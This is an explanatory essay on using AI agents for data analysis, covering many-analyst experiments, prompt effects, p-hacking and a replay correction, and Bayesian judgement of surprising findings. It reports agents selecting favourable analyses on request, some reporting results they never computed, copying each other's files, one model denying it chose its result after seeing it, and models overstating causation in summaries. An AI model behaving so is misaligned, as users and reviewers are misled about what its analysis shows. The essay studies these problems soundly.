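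Gao and Xiao's 150 agents also explored fewer methods than the human finance teams. The two Claude models in their experiment consistently favoured different measures, so much of the scatter came from differences between the models. The scatter hardly changed when other AI agents reviewed the reports and the analysts revised them. It fell sharply when the analysts saw the five top-rated reports, which Gao and Xiao attribute largely to imitation. In trial runs without strict separation, agents had found and copied each other's files. Agreement among agents that can see each other's work may therefore come from copying a single analysis.

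Gao and Xiao therefore used agents differently in a second experiment. For each of ten published studies, one agent listed the defensible ways to analyse the data, and another rejected the invalid ones before anyone had seen a result. A third ran all the remaining analyses, and a fourth checked the third's work. In eight of the ten studies, fewer than half of the valid analyses kept both the direction and the statistical significance of the published result. An AI decided which analyses were valid, so stricter or looser standards could change these figures. But listing the choices once seems a better way to explore them than relying on copies of one model to choose differently.

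### Telling an agent what to find

Agents follow instructions, so a user's opinion might influence their results. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the immigration task with two other prompts. In one, they told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and wanted tougher immigration laws. In the other, they told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table shows in how many of the 20 runs the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

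| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| Belief that immigration reduces support | 5 | 4 |
| Instruction to select supporting results | 18 | 5 |

The stated belief changed which countries and controls the agents chose, but barely changed their average estimates. For both agents, the average went from −0.008 to −0.007 on a standardised scale, where negative values fit the hypothesis. The changes in their conclusions were small enough to be due to chance. Among human teams, the third with the least favourable views of immigration averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for the middle third.

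That comparison does not show that people are more biased than agents. The difference among the human teams is small and comes from the data behind the disputed finding on ideology. The least favourable third contains 24 teams, but fewer than 16 of the 158 researchers wanted stricter laws, so at least a third of these teams had no member who did. The agents' prompt described a much stronger view than many people in that third held.

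When instructed to select supporting results, Claude Code declared support in 90% of its runs, up from 10%, but its estimates barely changed. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be due to chance. Codex mostly kept its original conclusions.

Alizadeh and colleagues think that Claude Code changed its conclusions mainly by leaving out decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. With the instruction to select, only eight did. But having a rule seems to have given little protection against that instruction, since at least six of those eight runs declared support, compared with none of the 11 under the neutral prompt. One run adopted a rule after seeing the results. It counted how many estimates had the expected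 sign, and 16 of 18 did. A rule helps only if someone checks that the agent wrote it before seeing the results and then followed it.

Bertran and colleagues tested the effect of prompts on a larger scale, with 4,946 runs of four models from the Claude and Qwen families. The agents analysed the football data, a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, and a US election survey with a question about television news. The five versions of the prompt ranged from scepticism about the hypothesis to a demand for the strongest possible evidence in its favour. From the most sceptical version to the most demanding, the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose by 34 percentage points for the election survey and 66 for the programming trial.

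In both studies, telling an agent what to believe had a modest effect, but telling it what to find could have a large one. The findings seem to differ on whether this effect extends to the statistical results. In Bertran and colleagues' football and programming tasks, prompts that asked for supporting evidence also lowered the p-values, while Alizadeh and colleagues found the estimates almost unchanged.

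Much of this conflict may come from what each group measured. Alizadeh and colleagues collected every estimate from a run, about 53 per run for Claude Code with the neutral prompt. An agent can base its conclusion on the few estimates that fit the hypothesis without changing the full set. Bertran and colleagues asked each agent for one main estimate and its p-value, so selection affects the reported number. They also used different models, and their prompts recommended specific tactics, such as one-sided tests. A user usually sees only the numbers that the agent chose to report, so the findings of Alizadeh and colleagues don't show that an agent's numbers can be trusted when its conclusions can't.

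Bertran and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check every run. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs with ordinary prompts and more than half of those whose prompts asked for supporting evidence. Excluding the rejected runs reduced the influence of the prompts but did not remove it. In pilot runs, some agents had reported results they never computed. Others had recalled the published football findings instead of analysing the data, which would make their answers match those of the human teams.

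### Agreement and accuracy

None of these comparisons has a known true effect, so matching the human median doesn't show that an agent's estimate is correct. All the teams might share an error, such as adjusting for birth weight when studying smoking and infant deaths, and an agent that agreed with them would then be wrong too. Huang and colleagues define an "AI error" as a departure from what the human teams did, but they take no position on whether the people or the model were right.

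Reproducing a published result is no better as a standard, because the published analysis may be wrong. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents the code from an earlier immigration study, both could reproduce its results perfectly, which shows only that they can run an analysis correctly.

The root mean squared error (RMSE), which the previous section used to compare estimators, shows what scatter can and can't establish:

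RMSE² = (average estimate − true effect)² + variance of the estimates

If two groups have the same average, the one with less scatter has the lower RMSE, whatever the true effect is. This is an argument for Grundl's agents, since RM Compare reports that both their means and medians were close to the human ones. But less scatter helps very little if both groups' averages are far from the true effect.

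The table gives invented examples in percentage points. The last column assumes that each analysis deviates from its group's average independently of the others.

| | Average minus true effect | Standard deviation | RMSE of one analysis | RMSE of the average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 1 | 3 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| One model, same average | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| One model, different average | 3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

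In the last row, a single AI run is about as accurate as a single human team. But averaging 100 human teams removes most of their error, while averaging 100 runs removes almost none. The runs also agree closely with each other, so they look more reliable than the human teams. The big data paradox is similar, but involves adding survey responses instead of runs.

Using models from different companies might help, but those models may share errors too. In Alizadeh and colleagues' comparison, Claude Code and Codex had a median similarity of 0.55 to each other, compared with 0.38 and 0.45 to the human models. Human teams are not fully independent either, because people learn from the same textbooks and use the same data. Researchers can tell which group has the larger shared error only when the correct answer is known.

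Simulations provide such answers. In *CauProphet* (2026), for example, AI systems estimate effects in three simulated systems with 800 observations each. A more convincing test would use real treatments whose effects have been measured in randomised trials. Organisers would give human teams and AI agents the observational records and ask both to estimate the effect in the population and over the period that the trial covers.

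The trial's result would have to remain secret until everyone had submitted an estimate, because a model might otherwise learn it in training or find it online. Only two of Wang and Schneeweiss's 32 drug trials would have met this condition.

The test would also need many different treatments. A thousand runs on one question show precisely how much a model's answers vary, but they provide only one example of the error those answers share, which can be small by luck. The organisers would have to subtract the chance error in each trial, as Chetty and colleagues did, and check how often each side's 95% intervals contained the trial's result after allowing for that error. The people should be trained analysts with the same software as the models and enough time to use it.

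People did better in older comparisons on tasks with more checkable answers. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, had teams look for errors in published social science. Human-only teams found significantly more major errors than AI-assisted or AI-led teams. But the first version of the paper appeared in January 2025, and models have since become far better at finding errors.

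The main obstacle to a proper test is the amount of human work it requires. According to Gao and Xiao, Menkveld's finance study involved 343 researchers and about 27 years of work in total. Gao and Xiao's own experiment with 150 agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

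## Searching for a significant result

AI agents are so cheap to run that one researcher can try hundreds of analyses and report only the most striking result. That result may be striking only because the researcher tried so many analyses, even if the agents carried out every one correctly.

### How many tests produce a false finding

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. When a treatment does nothing, a correct test still gives p ≤ 0.05 5% of the time. That error rate holds only if researchers chose the analysis before seeing the results.

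Suppose an analyst runs 20 independent tests, each on a treatment that does nothing. Each test has a 95% chance of finding nothing, so the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A reader who sees only the significant test will assume that the risk of a false positive was 5%. Recording more patients does not help, because a test of an effect that is truly zero gives p ≤ 0.05 equally often at any sample size. Recording more columns makes the problem worse, because an analyst who tests 400 columns unrelated to the outcome will get about 20 significant results.

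The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests and a threshold of 0.05, a result must reach p ≤ 0.0025. To apply the correction, one has to know how many tests to count.

People searched for significant results long before AI agents did. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect and the researcher could make a few ordinary choices. Each began with 20 people per group.

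| What the researcher may do | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test finds nothing | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment. Twenty students listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with p = 0.040. A song cannot change anyone's date of birth, and they got the result by making choices like those in the table.

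Such choices are common and often defensible. Simmons and colleagues looked at about 30 psychology articles and found that the cutoff for a "too slow" reaction ranged from one second to five. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) lists 34 points where researchers can make such choices. Looking back, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) wrote that everyone had known selective reporting was wrong, but thought it was wrong only "the way it is wrong to jaywalk". Their simulations convinced them it was far more serious.

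The main remedy for searching for a significant result is preregistration, in which researchers publish their planned analysis before they collect any data. This is impossible for records that already exist. For those, Simmons and colleagues advise researchers to disclose every measure and exclusion, and to show that the result survives many equally valid analyses.

### Agents on data with no effects

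Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested whether AI agents search in the same way. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants each. They assigned people to the programme at random, so there was no confounding, and the programme had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured after 6 and 12 months. They asked an agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. The agent could compare outcomes and groups of participants as it liked, and the prompt told it to discuss the finding's exploratory nature.

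The table shows how often each agent led its report with a significant result. The last two columns cover only those reports and describe their opening lines.

| Agent | Led with p ≤ 0.05 | Median number of tests the agent counted | Opening gives no concrete reason for doubt | Opening says the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 90 | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% | 312 | 70% | 18% |
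| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 31% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 35% | 54% |

The false findings came from choosing the analysis after looking at the data, not from the agents' code. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's chosen analyses on new datasets with no effects, between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, close to the correct 5%. The simulated trials might have encouraged this kind of searching more than usual, so the researchers also used data from three published studies, with treatments they had made meaningless by shuffling or inventing them. Luna led with a significant result in 97% of 102 runs on these data.

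Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all runs in which the agent led with a false finding and gave no concrete reason in the opening to doubt it. That share is roughly 83% for Luna, 62% for Sol, 23% for Sonnet and 19% for Opus. The Claude agents often presented a significant result and then immediately said that it did not hold up.

These rates don't show that agents search more than people do. *False-Positive Psychology* calculated the 61% for an imaginary researcher who uses all four freedoms, and nobody gave human analysts the employment data. Many people would probably also lead with a significant result if a colleague asked them for one compelling finding.

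### Why an agent's own correction is not enough

Sol, Sonnet and Opus applied some correction for multiple tests to nearly all their significant findings, and Luna did so for 58%. But the p-value they returned as the main result was never the corrected one, and the opening of the report included the corrected value in only 7% to 25% of cases.

Counting the tests an agent ran also gives the wrong number if the agent decides what to test as it goes. Suppose an agent tests the effect on earnings, finds p = 0.03 and stops after that one test. If it had found no significant effect on earnings, it would have tested employment and health, and it might have reported one of those. A valid count has to include the tests the agent would have run if the data had been different.

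The number of tests an agent counts varies widely. When Sol analysed a well-known dataset on minimum wages, it counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70 to correct for them. On random parts of the same data, it counted anywhere from 6 to 194. Whether a finding is still significant after the agent's correction therefore depends partly on how many tests the agent happened to run.

### The replay correction

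Gunsilius and colleagues propose measuring how much the agent's choice depends on the result, without trying to list everything it might have tested. Take one analysis, and suppose that the effect it tests is really zero. Let *p* be its p-value on a random dataset and *u* the p-value that the agent reported. For an analysis fixed in advance, P(p ≤ u) = u. What the reader needs is the same probability among the datasets on which the agent chooses this analysis. Bayes' rule gives

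P(p ≤ u | chosen) = P(chosen | p ≤ u) × P(p ≤ u) / P(chosen)

Replacing P(p ≤ u) with *u* turns this into

corrected p-value = u × λ, where λ = P(chosen | p ≤ u) / P(chosen)

The multiplier λ is the agent's chance of choosing the analysis when the result is at least this favourable, divided by its chance of choosing it overall. Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03. If it chooses the analysis on 20% of the datasets where the result is at least that favourable and on 10% of all datasets, λ is 2 and the corrected p-value is 0.06. If the result doesn't affect the choice, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same.

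The formula also reproduces the earlier example. For an analyst who always reports the smallest of 20 independent p-values, λ at 0.05 is about 12.8, so the corrected value is 0.64.

To estimate λ, the researcher does the following:

1. Run the agent on the full dataset. It reports a p-value and saves a program that repeats only its chosen analysis.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data, without repeating anyone. Repeated rows could look odd to an agent and change its behaviour.
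3. Run the saved program on each subsample. Put those with a p-value no higher than the original in one pile and the rest in another.
4. Give subsamples from both piles to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt. Once a copy has committed to an analysis, check whether it tests the same thing as the original.
5. Write a₁ for the share of copies that chose the original analysis in the favourable pile, and a₀ for the share in the other pile. Then λ = a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

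The denominator is the agent's overall chance of choosing the analysis if there is no effect, because a share *u* of datasets would then be favourable.

The method assumes that the result influences the agent's choice of analysis about as strongly in the subsamples as in the full dataset. This could fail if the full data show a pattern that affects the choice but is too faint to see in a small subsample. The method also assumes that the agent accurately reports which analysis it ran and whether two analyses match. The original test must also be valid for an analysis fixed in advance, and the agent must choose the same analysis often enough to measure. On 19 of 99 datasets with no effects, no copy chose the original analysis again, so the method could not produce an estimate.

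Researchers can measure an agent's search afterwards by rerunning the agent. Using a language model does not change it, and it keeps no memory between runs unless someone stores notes for it, so a copy that starts from the same prompt and files has the same tendencies, with new randomness. A person who has analysed a dataset once remembers what worked, and 500 other people may choose differently from that person. A human analyst's search therefore stays hidden unless the analyst recorded it or preregistered a plan.

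In the simulations, Gunsilius and colleagues counted a finding as significant only if the upper 95% limit for its corrected p-value was below 0.05. With 640 replays per dataset, the correction reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. However, the method misses more real effects than a test planned in advance. When the programme really raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the planned test detected this 79% of the time, and the replay method detected an effect 49% of the time. For a rise of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.

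### Minimum wages and immigration

The minimum-wage data come from a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger. They surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05, with neighbouring Pennsylvania as the comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues asked Luna for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses it could justify. Luna reported that the rise had added 2.97 employees per restaurant, with p = 0.025. In a similar analysis, Card and Krueger had found an increase of 2.30, with p = 0.055.

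Copies of Luna chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. This gives λ = 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.043, with an upper limit of 0.052, so the finding narrowly fails the stricter test. The agents had four main ways to measure employment, and they picked each one at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result.

Reading the analyses one by one would not have revealed the bias. GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed Luna's analyses, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the reviews, and together they judged 99.5% of the analyses to be methodologically sound. The bias came from making defensible choices after seeing the results.

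Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, declined to lead with the most compelling result in 97% of its replays of the same task. It wrote in one report that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence", and its multiplier, λ, was 1.00, consistent with that statement. Sonnet mentioned Card and Krueger in 19% of its replays, so it might have been repeating an analysis it remembered, but λ was still only 1.01 when the researchers disguised the data. The same model led with false findings in 74% of the employment trials, so its restraint depends on the task.

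Luna's statements were less reliable. In the immigration task, a researcher whose team worked with groups in favour of more open immigration asked for the "most compelling finding" on whether immigration erodes support for the welfare state, using surveys of 154,921 people in 46 countries. Luna estimated the same model for six kinds of support and described these extra tests as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". But it then led with support for the unemployed because that had the clearest negative estimate. This support was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale where the immigrant share of the population was 10 percentage points higher (p = 0.012).

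Copies of Luna chose this analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others, so λ was 2.42. Luna had selected its result, although it denied doing so. The corrected p-value was 0.030, with an upper limit below 0.05, so the result remained significant.

In both applications, the subsamples contained more than a third of the restaurants or countries, but the mathematical guarantee holds only when they are a small fraction of the data. The corrected values are therefore less certain than those in the simulations, where the subsamples contained a tenth of the data.

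The sponsor's politics had little influence on Luna, which led with the same negative finding in 13 of 20 runs for the pro-immigration team and 11 of 20 for a team that wanted less immigration. Gunsilius and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Jiacheng Miao and colleagues in which agents played people with strong views on immigration. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 opponents of immigration found a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 supporters found a significant positive one. With Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, no agent found a significant effect in the direction of its assigned views. Newer agents seem less swayed by an opinion, but a request for a compelling finding still affects what they report. Similarly, in Alizadeh and colleagues' study, an instruction to select supporting results changed one agent's verdicts.

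### What the correction leaves out

The replay correction deals only with selection. Every subsample contains the same hidden confounding as the full dataset, so replaying the agent cannot reveal it.

In the earlier example with a million people per group, confounding alone gave a useless treatment a p-value so small that multiplying it by 20 would make no practical difference. Confounding could also explain Luna's immigration finding. The corrected p-value of 0.030 is evidence that support for the unemployed is lower in countries with more immigrants, but these countries also differ in wealth, history and welfare systems.

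### When a link becomes a cause in the summary

A careful report would call Luna's immigration result an association. *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* (2026), from the Annenberg School for Communication, explains that published research often presents associations as causal. Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues used AI to classify 194,631 social science articles that used a single snapshot of data, with no experiment or measurements over time. They found causal language in the titles or abstracts of 46%. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License*, the share rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024.

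The team also tested how people and AI pass on such claims. Silicon Canals reports that 1,105 American adults with degrees took part, and most summarised one of four versions of a real abstract. GPT-4.1 summarised the same texts. The table shows how many summaries made a causal claim.

| Version of the abstract | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 71% | 99% |
| Original, plus a note that the study could not establish causation | 64% | 42% |
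| Original, plus the note and feedback labelled as coming from an AI | 59% | 30% |
| Rewritten to describe only an association | 50% | 90% |

The note barely changed what people wrote, and the reduction in causal claims could be due to chance. Rewriting the abstract worked better for them. GPT-4.1, an old model, responded strongly to the note but turned 90% of the rewritten abstracts back into causal claims. Its 99% on the original abstracts partly reflects faithful copying of their wording. The 90% is more worrying because the rewritten abstracts made no causal claim to copy.

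In a follow-up with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate of unhedged causal claims depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers asked for plain language or for the study's real-world significance, every model made such claims more often than the abstracts did. When they asked for caution, the rate averaged 5%. Someone who wants a simple explanation of a study is therefore more likely to get an overstated one, unless they also ask the model to be careful about causation. *Narrative License* adds that a model's summary can shift with the user's beliefs, so two people who ask about the same paper may get different accounts of its findings.

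## How to weigh a counterintuitive finding

The probability that a finding is true depends partly on how likely the claim was before anyone tested it, so a p-value, even one corrected for searching, does not give that probability. That earlier likelihood matters most for a counterintuitive finding, one that informed people would have thought unlikely before they saw it.

People can wrongly reject a finding because it is counterintuitive, or wrongly accept it because a capable machine produced it. Guarding against one error usually makes the other more likely. For example, a hospital that ignores every surprising result from its AI agent avoids acting on false results but also misses all the surprising results that are true.

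### From a significant result to a probability

Suppose researchers test 2,000 claims, half of them true. Their tests detect a real effect 80% of the time (80% power), so 800 of the 1,000 true claims pass. The tests also have a 5% false-positive rate, so 50 of the 1,000 false claims pass too. A claim that passes therefore has an 800/850, or 94%, probability of being true.

Now suppose that only 5% of the 2,000 claims are true, as might happen if all of them sound odd. Then 80 of the 100 true claims pass, along with 95 of the 1,900 false ones, and a claim that passes is true with probability 80/175, or 46%. The general formula, from Bayes' rule, is

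P(true | significant) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the prior probability that the claim is true, *s* is the test's power, and *f* is its false-positive rate. Confounding or searching for significant results can raise *f* far above 5%.

| Prior | Probability of being true, if *f* is 5% | Probability of being true, if *f* is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 73% |
| 20% | 80% | 40% |
| 5% | 46% | 12% |

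A rate of 30% is plausible. In the earlier example of a useless treatment and a hidden confounder, 29% of analyses with 10,000 people per group would find a significant effect. With a million per group, nearly all of them would. Real effects would nearly always be significant too, so a significant result would leave a 5% prior at 5%. The analyst would then have to ask whether the effect is too large for confounding to explain.

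The formula also treats all significant results alike, although a p-value of 0.05 is weaker evidence than one of 0.001. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) estimates that a finding in experimental economics has a 25% chance of replicating if its p-value is 0.05, and a 40% chance if it is 0.01. These figures are not the probabilities that the findings are true, because a true effect can fail to replicate by chance. They also come from experiments, so they don't reflect the risk of confounding in observational data.

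How probable a claim must be before someone acts on it depends on the cost of each error. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, gives a simple threshold from decision theory:

threshold = cost of accepting a false claim / (cost of accepting a false claim + cost of rejecting a true one)

If accepting a false claim is four times as bad as rejecting a true one, a claim should be accepted only if it is more than 80% likely to be true. If rejecting a true claim is nineteen times as bad as accepting a false one, the threshold is 5%. A claim with a 46% chance of being true is therefore too weak a reason to withdraw an effective drug, but it may justify a precaution that would do little harm if the claim were false.

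### When the prior comes from a poor intuition

For a surprising claim, the 5% prior usually comes from a feeling that the claim is implausible. That feeling can be treated as another test, with its own error rates.

Suppose that one in five of the claims researchers test in some field is true, and that an experienced doctor finds 95% of the false claims implausible, but also 20% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, the doctor would find 760 false ones and 40 true ones implausible. A claim the doctor finds implausible therefore has a 40/800, or 5%, chance of being true, so the doctor's prior is reasonable.

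Now suppose the claims concern interactions among four hundred columns of hospital records, and the doctor finds true claims implausible as often as false ones. Her sense of implausibility is then uninformative, so the prior should be 20%, the share of all such claims that are true. After a significant result, the probability that the claim is true is 80%, compared with 46% under the 5% prior. If the false-positive rate is 30%, those figures are 40% and 12%. A doctor who keeps using the 5% prior will reject too many surprising claims that are true.

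Distrusting intuition is a reason to go back to the base rate, not to adopt a prior of 50%. The base rate may be very low when a machine tests thousands of links that nobody had a reason to expect.

### How beliefs affect the grading of evidence

In Bayes' rule, the prior and the strength of the evidence are separate. People often mix them by judging a study's methods according to whether they like its result.

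In the best-known experiment, published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 Stanford students who favoured the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared neighbouring states and the other compared murder rates before and after a change in the law, and the experimenters varied which method went with which result. The students rated how well each study had been conducted, from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people online.

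| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 1979: study finding that it deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| 1979: study finding that it does not | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Repeat: study finding that it deters murder | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Repeat: study finding that it does not | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Both groups rated the study that agreed with them more highly, in 1979 and in the repeat. Lord and colleagues also reported that reading the mixed evidence made both groups more extreme, but this result is much weaker because it relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed and had no comparison group that read something else. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents moved towards the evidence they read. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that mixed evidence sometimes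 makes people more extreme, but not often. So people may call a study bad and still learn from it.

Scientists also judge a study's methods by its results. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described the same procedures but different results. MacCoun reports that reviewers rated the methods more favourably when the results supported their own views. Reviewers who disliked the results were also more likely to notice an accidental misprint in the manuscript. Their extra care was useful, but results that reviewers liked got less checking.

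Jonathan Koehler tested scientists who disagreed much more strongly in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993). He sent descriptions of an invented telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, according to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013). The descriptions varied in their results and the quality of their methods, such as whether the judges were blind. The response rate was 38% among the parapsychologists and 30% among the sceptics. Both groups gave higher ratings to experiments whose results agreed with their beliefs. The tendency was stronger among the sceptics, though that difference could be due to chance.

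Asking people how they would have judged the same study with the opposite result seems to remove the bias. MacCoun describes a later experiment by Lord and colleagues in which this question removed it, but telling people to be unbiased did not. A doctor reading an AI agent's report could ask how they would have judged its methods if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

### When it is rational to grade by the result

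Some of this behaviour is reasonable. If a bathroom scale shows nine kilograms for an adult, the reading alone is enough to conclude that the scale is probably broken.

Suppose that a reader thinks a study has an 80% chance of being sound. A sound study always gives the right answer, and a flawed one is right half of the time. If the study supports a claim with a 5% prior, the chance that it is sound falls to

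(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.04/0.14 ≈ 29%

The claim's probability rises from 5% to 32%. If the study had given the result the reader expected, the chance that it was sound would have risen to 88%. So the reader can rationally trust the same methods much less after a surprising result than after an expected one. The sceptics in Koehler's study may have been doing this, since they had good reason to think telepathy very unlikely.

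Counting the prior twice is a mistake. A reader who marks the study down to 29% because the result is surprising, and then combines that with the 5% prior as if the two were independent, will conclude that the claim has only a 9% chance of being true. The correct figure is 32%. A low prior also doesn't justify faulting a method only when it gives an answer the reader doubts. Whether comparing neighbouring states is a good way to study the death penalty doesn't depend on what the comparison shows.

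Trpin and Justin's *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry* compares two cases from physics. In 2011 the OPERA experiment appeared to show, with very strong statistical evidence, neutrinos travelling faster than light. Most physicists suspected an error because the result contradicted relativity, and the cause turned out to be a badly connected fibre-optic cable. In 1913 Robert Millikan published a slightly wrong value for the electron's charge because he had used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Later experimenters often got better values but dismissed them as outliers because they disagreed with Millikan's, and the correction took decades.

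Trpin and Justin simulated learners who rejected any evidence that fitted badly with their existing beliefs. This made the learners' beliefs more accurate when much of the evidence was wrong at random, but less accurate when there was little random error or when the evidence was biased in one direction. Large confounded datasets have little random error and a lot of bias, so the simulation suggests that rejecting counterintuitive findings may work worst on them, although it didn't model confounding.

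### Surprise and replication

In psychology, surprising findings seem to be false more often than unsurprising ones, which is a reason to give intuition more weight. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the 97 that had originally reported an effect, 35 replicated, meaning the new study found a significant effect in the same direction. More surprising findings tended to replicate less often, with a correlation of −0.244.

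The link between surprise and failure to replicate is modest. The strength of the original evidence predicted replication somewhat better, with a correlation of −0.327 for the original p-value. Of the studies with a p-value below 0.001, 20 of 32 replicated, compared with 2 of 11 with a p-value above 0.04. Surprising findings may also have had weaker evidence, in which case part of the link is confounded.

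The low overall replication rate is roughly what the formula predicts for a field that tests many unlikely claims with small samples. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) assumes a prior of 10% and a power of 35% for psychology before its recent reforms. Under those assumptions, 44% of significant findings would be true. If replications detect 75% of true effects and 5% of false ones, about 36% of replications should succeed, which matches the observed rate. But nobody can observe the prior directly, and other combinations of prior and power would fit too.

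People with no training in the field can partly predict which findings will fail to replicate. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) described 27 well-known findings to 233 people without a PhD in psychology. Their predictions were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. The statistical model in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) did slightly better, with 70% accuracy, similar to markets in which scientists bet on the outcomes.

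Predictions of replication that are 59% accurate justify only a small adjustment. If people are equally accurate about findings that replicate and findings that don't, a prediction of failure divides the odds of replication by 59/41, or 1.44. That lowers a probability of 20% to 15%, whereas a strong feeling of implausibility might suggest 5%. Averaging many people's predictions should help, and *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* notes that people as a group are quite good at predicting replicability.

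The findings were also about human behaviour, where human intuition should be most reliable if it evolved for social life. Intuition about whether one blood test affects the link between two others is probably less reliable. Replication only tests whether an effect shows up again, and a confounded link in hospital records would show up again in next year's records.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One program learned readable rules from patients' records, including a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The treatment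 worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than others.

The rule therefore correctly predicted what happened under normal care. But the researchers wanted to use it to decide whom to treat at home, where asthmatics would not have had the intensive care that protected them in hospital. The intuitive objection to the rule was right, and knowledge of how hospitals work explained the pattern. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) points out that people with asthma also tend to see a doctor sooner, so intensive care may not be the whole explanation.

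The most accurate model in the project was a neural network. On one dataset, it gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a standard regression. The researchers still chose the regression for use on patients because, although they could have corrected the neural network's treatment of asthma, they could not see what else it had learned.

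They were right to worry. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 of the patients, and it also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death, probably for similar reasons. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old program had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had noticed those patterns. People can use intuition to question only the patterns they see, and they would have accepted a misleading pattern that looked sensible even if they had seen it.

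### Hormone therapy and the heart

That is roughly what happened with hormone therapy for the menopause. Heart disease becomes more common in women after the menopause, when oestrogen levels fall, so replacing the hormones seemed likely to protect the heart. Observational studies supported this idea. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that combined many of them and found a relative risk of heart disease of 0.66 among women taking oestrogen with progestin, the other main hormone. For oestrogen alone it was 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.75.

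In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial of the combined therapy in more than 16,000 women, found harm instead of the expected protection. Women who took the hormones had a 29% higher rate of heart disease (95% interval 2% to 63%) and a 41% higher rate of stroke than women who took a placebo. The absolute increase in risk was small, as *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* notes.

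The usual suspicion was that healthier women had chosen to take hormones. *Point* describes a different problem, which a later reanalysis suggested. The combined therapy raises the risk of a heart attack mainly in the first years. Many of the observational studies had enrolled women already taking hormones, most of whom were past that period, so women who had a heart attack soon after starting were missing from the comparison.

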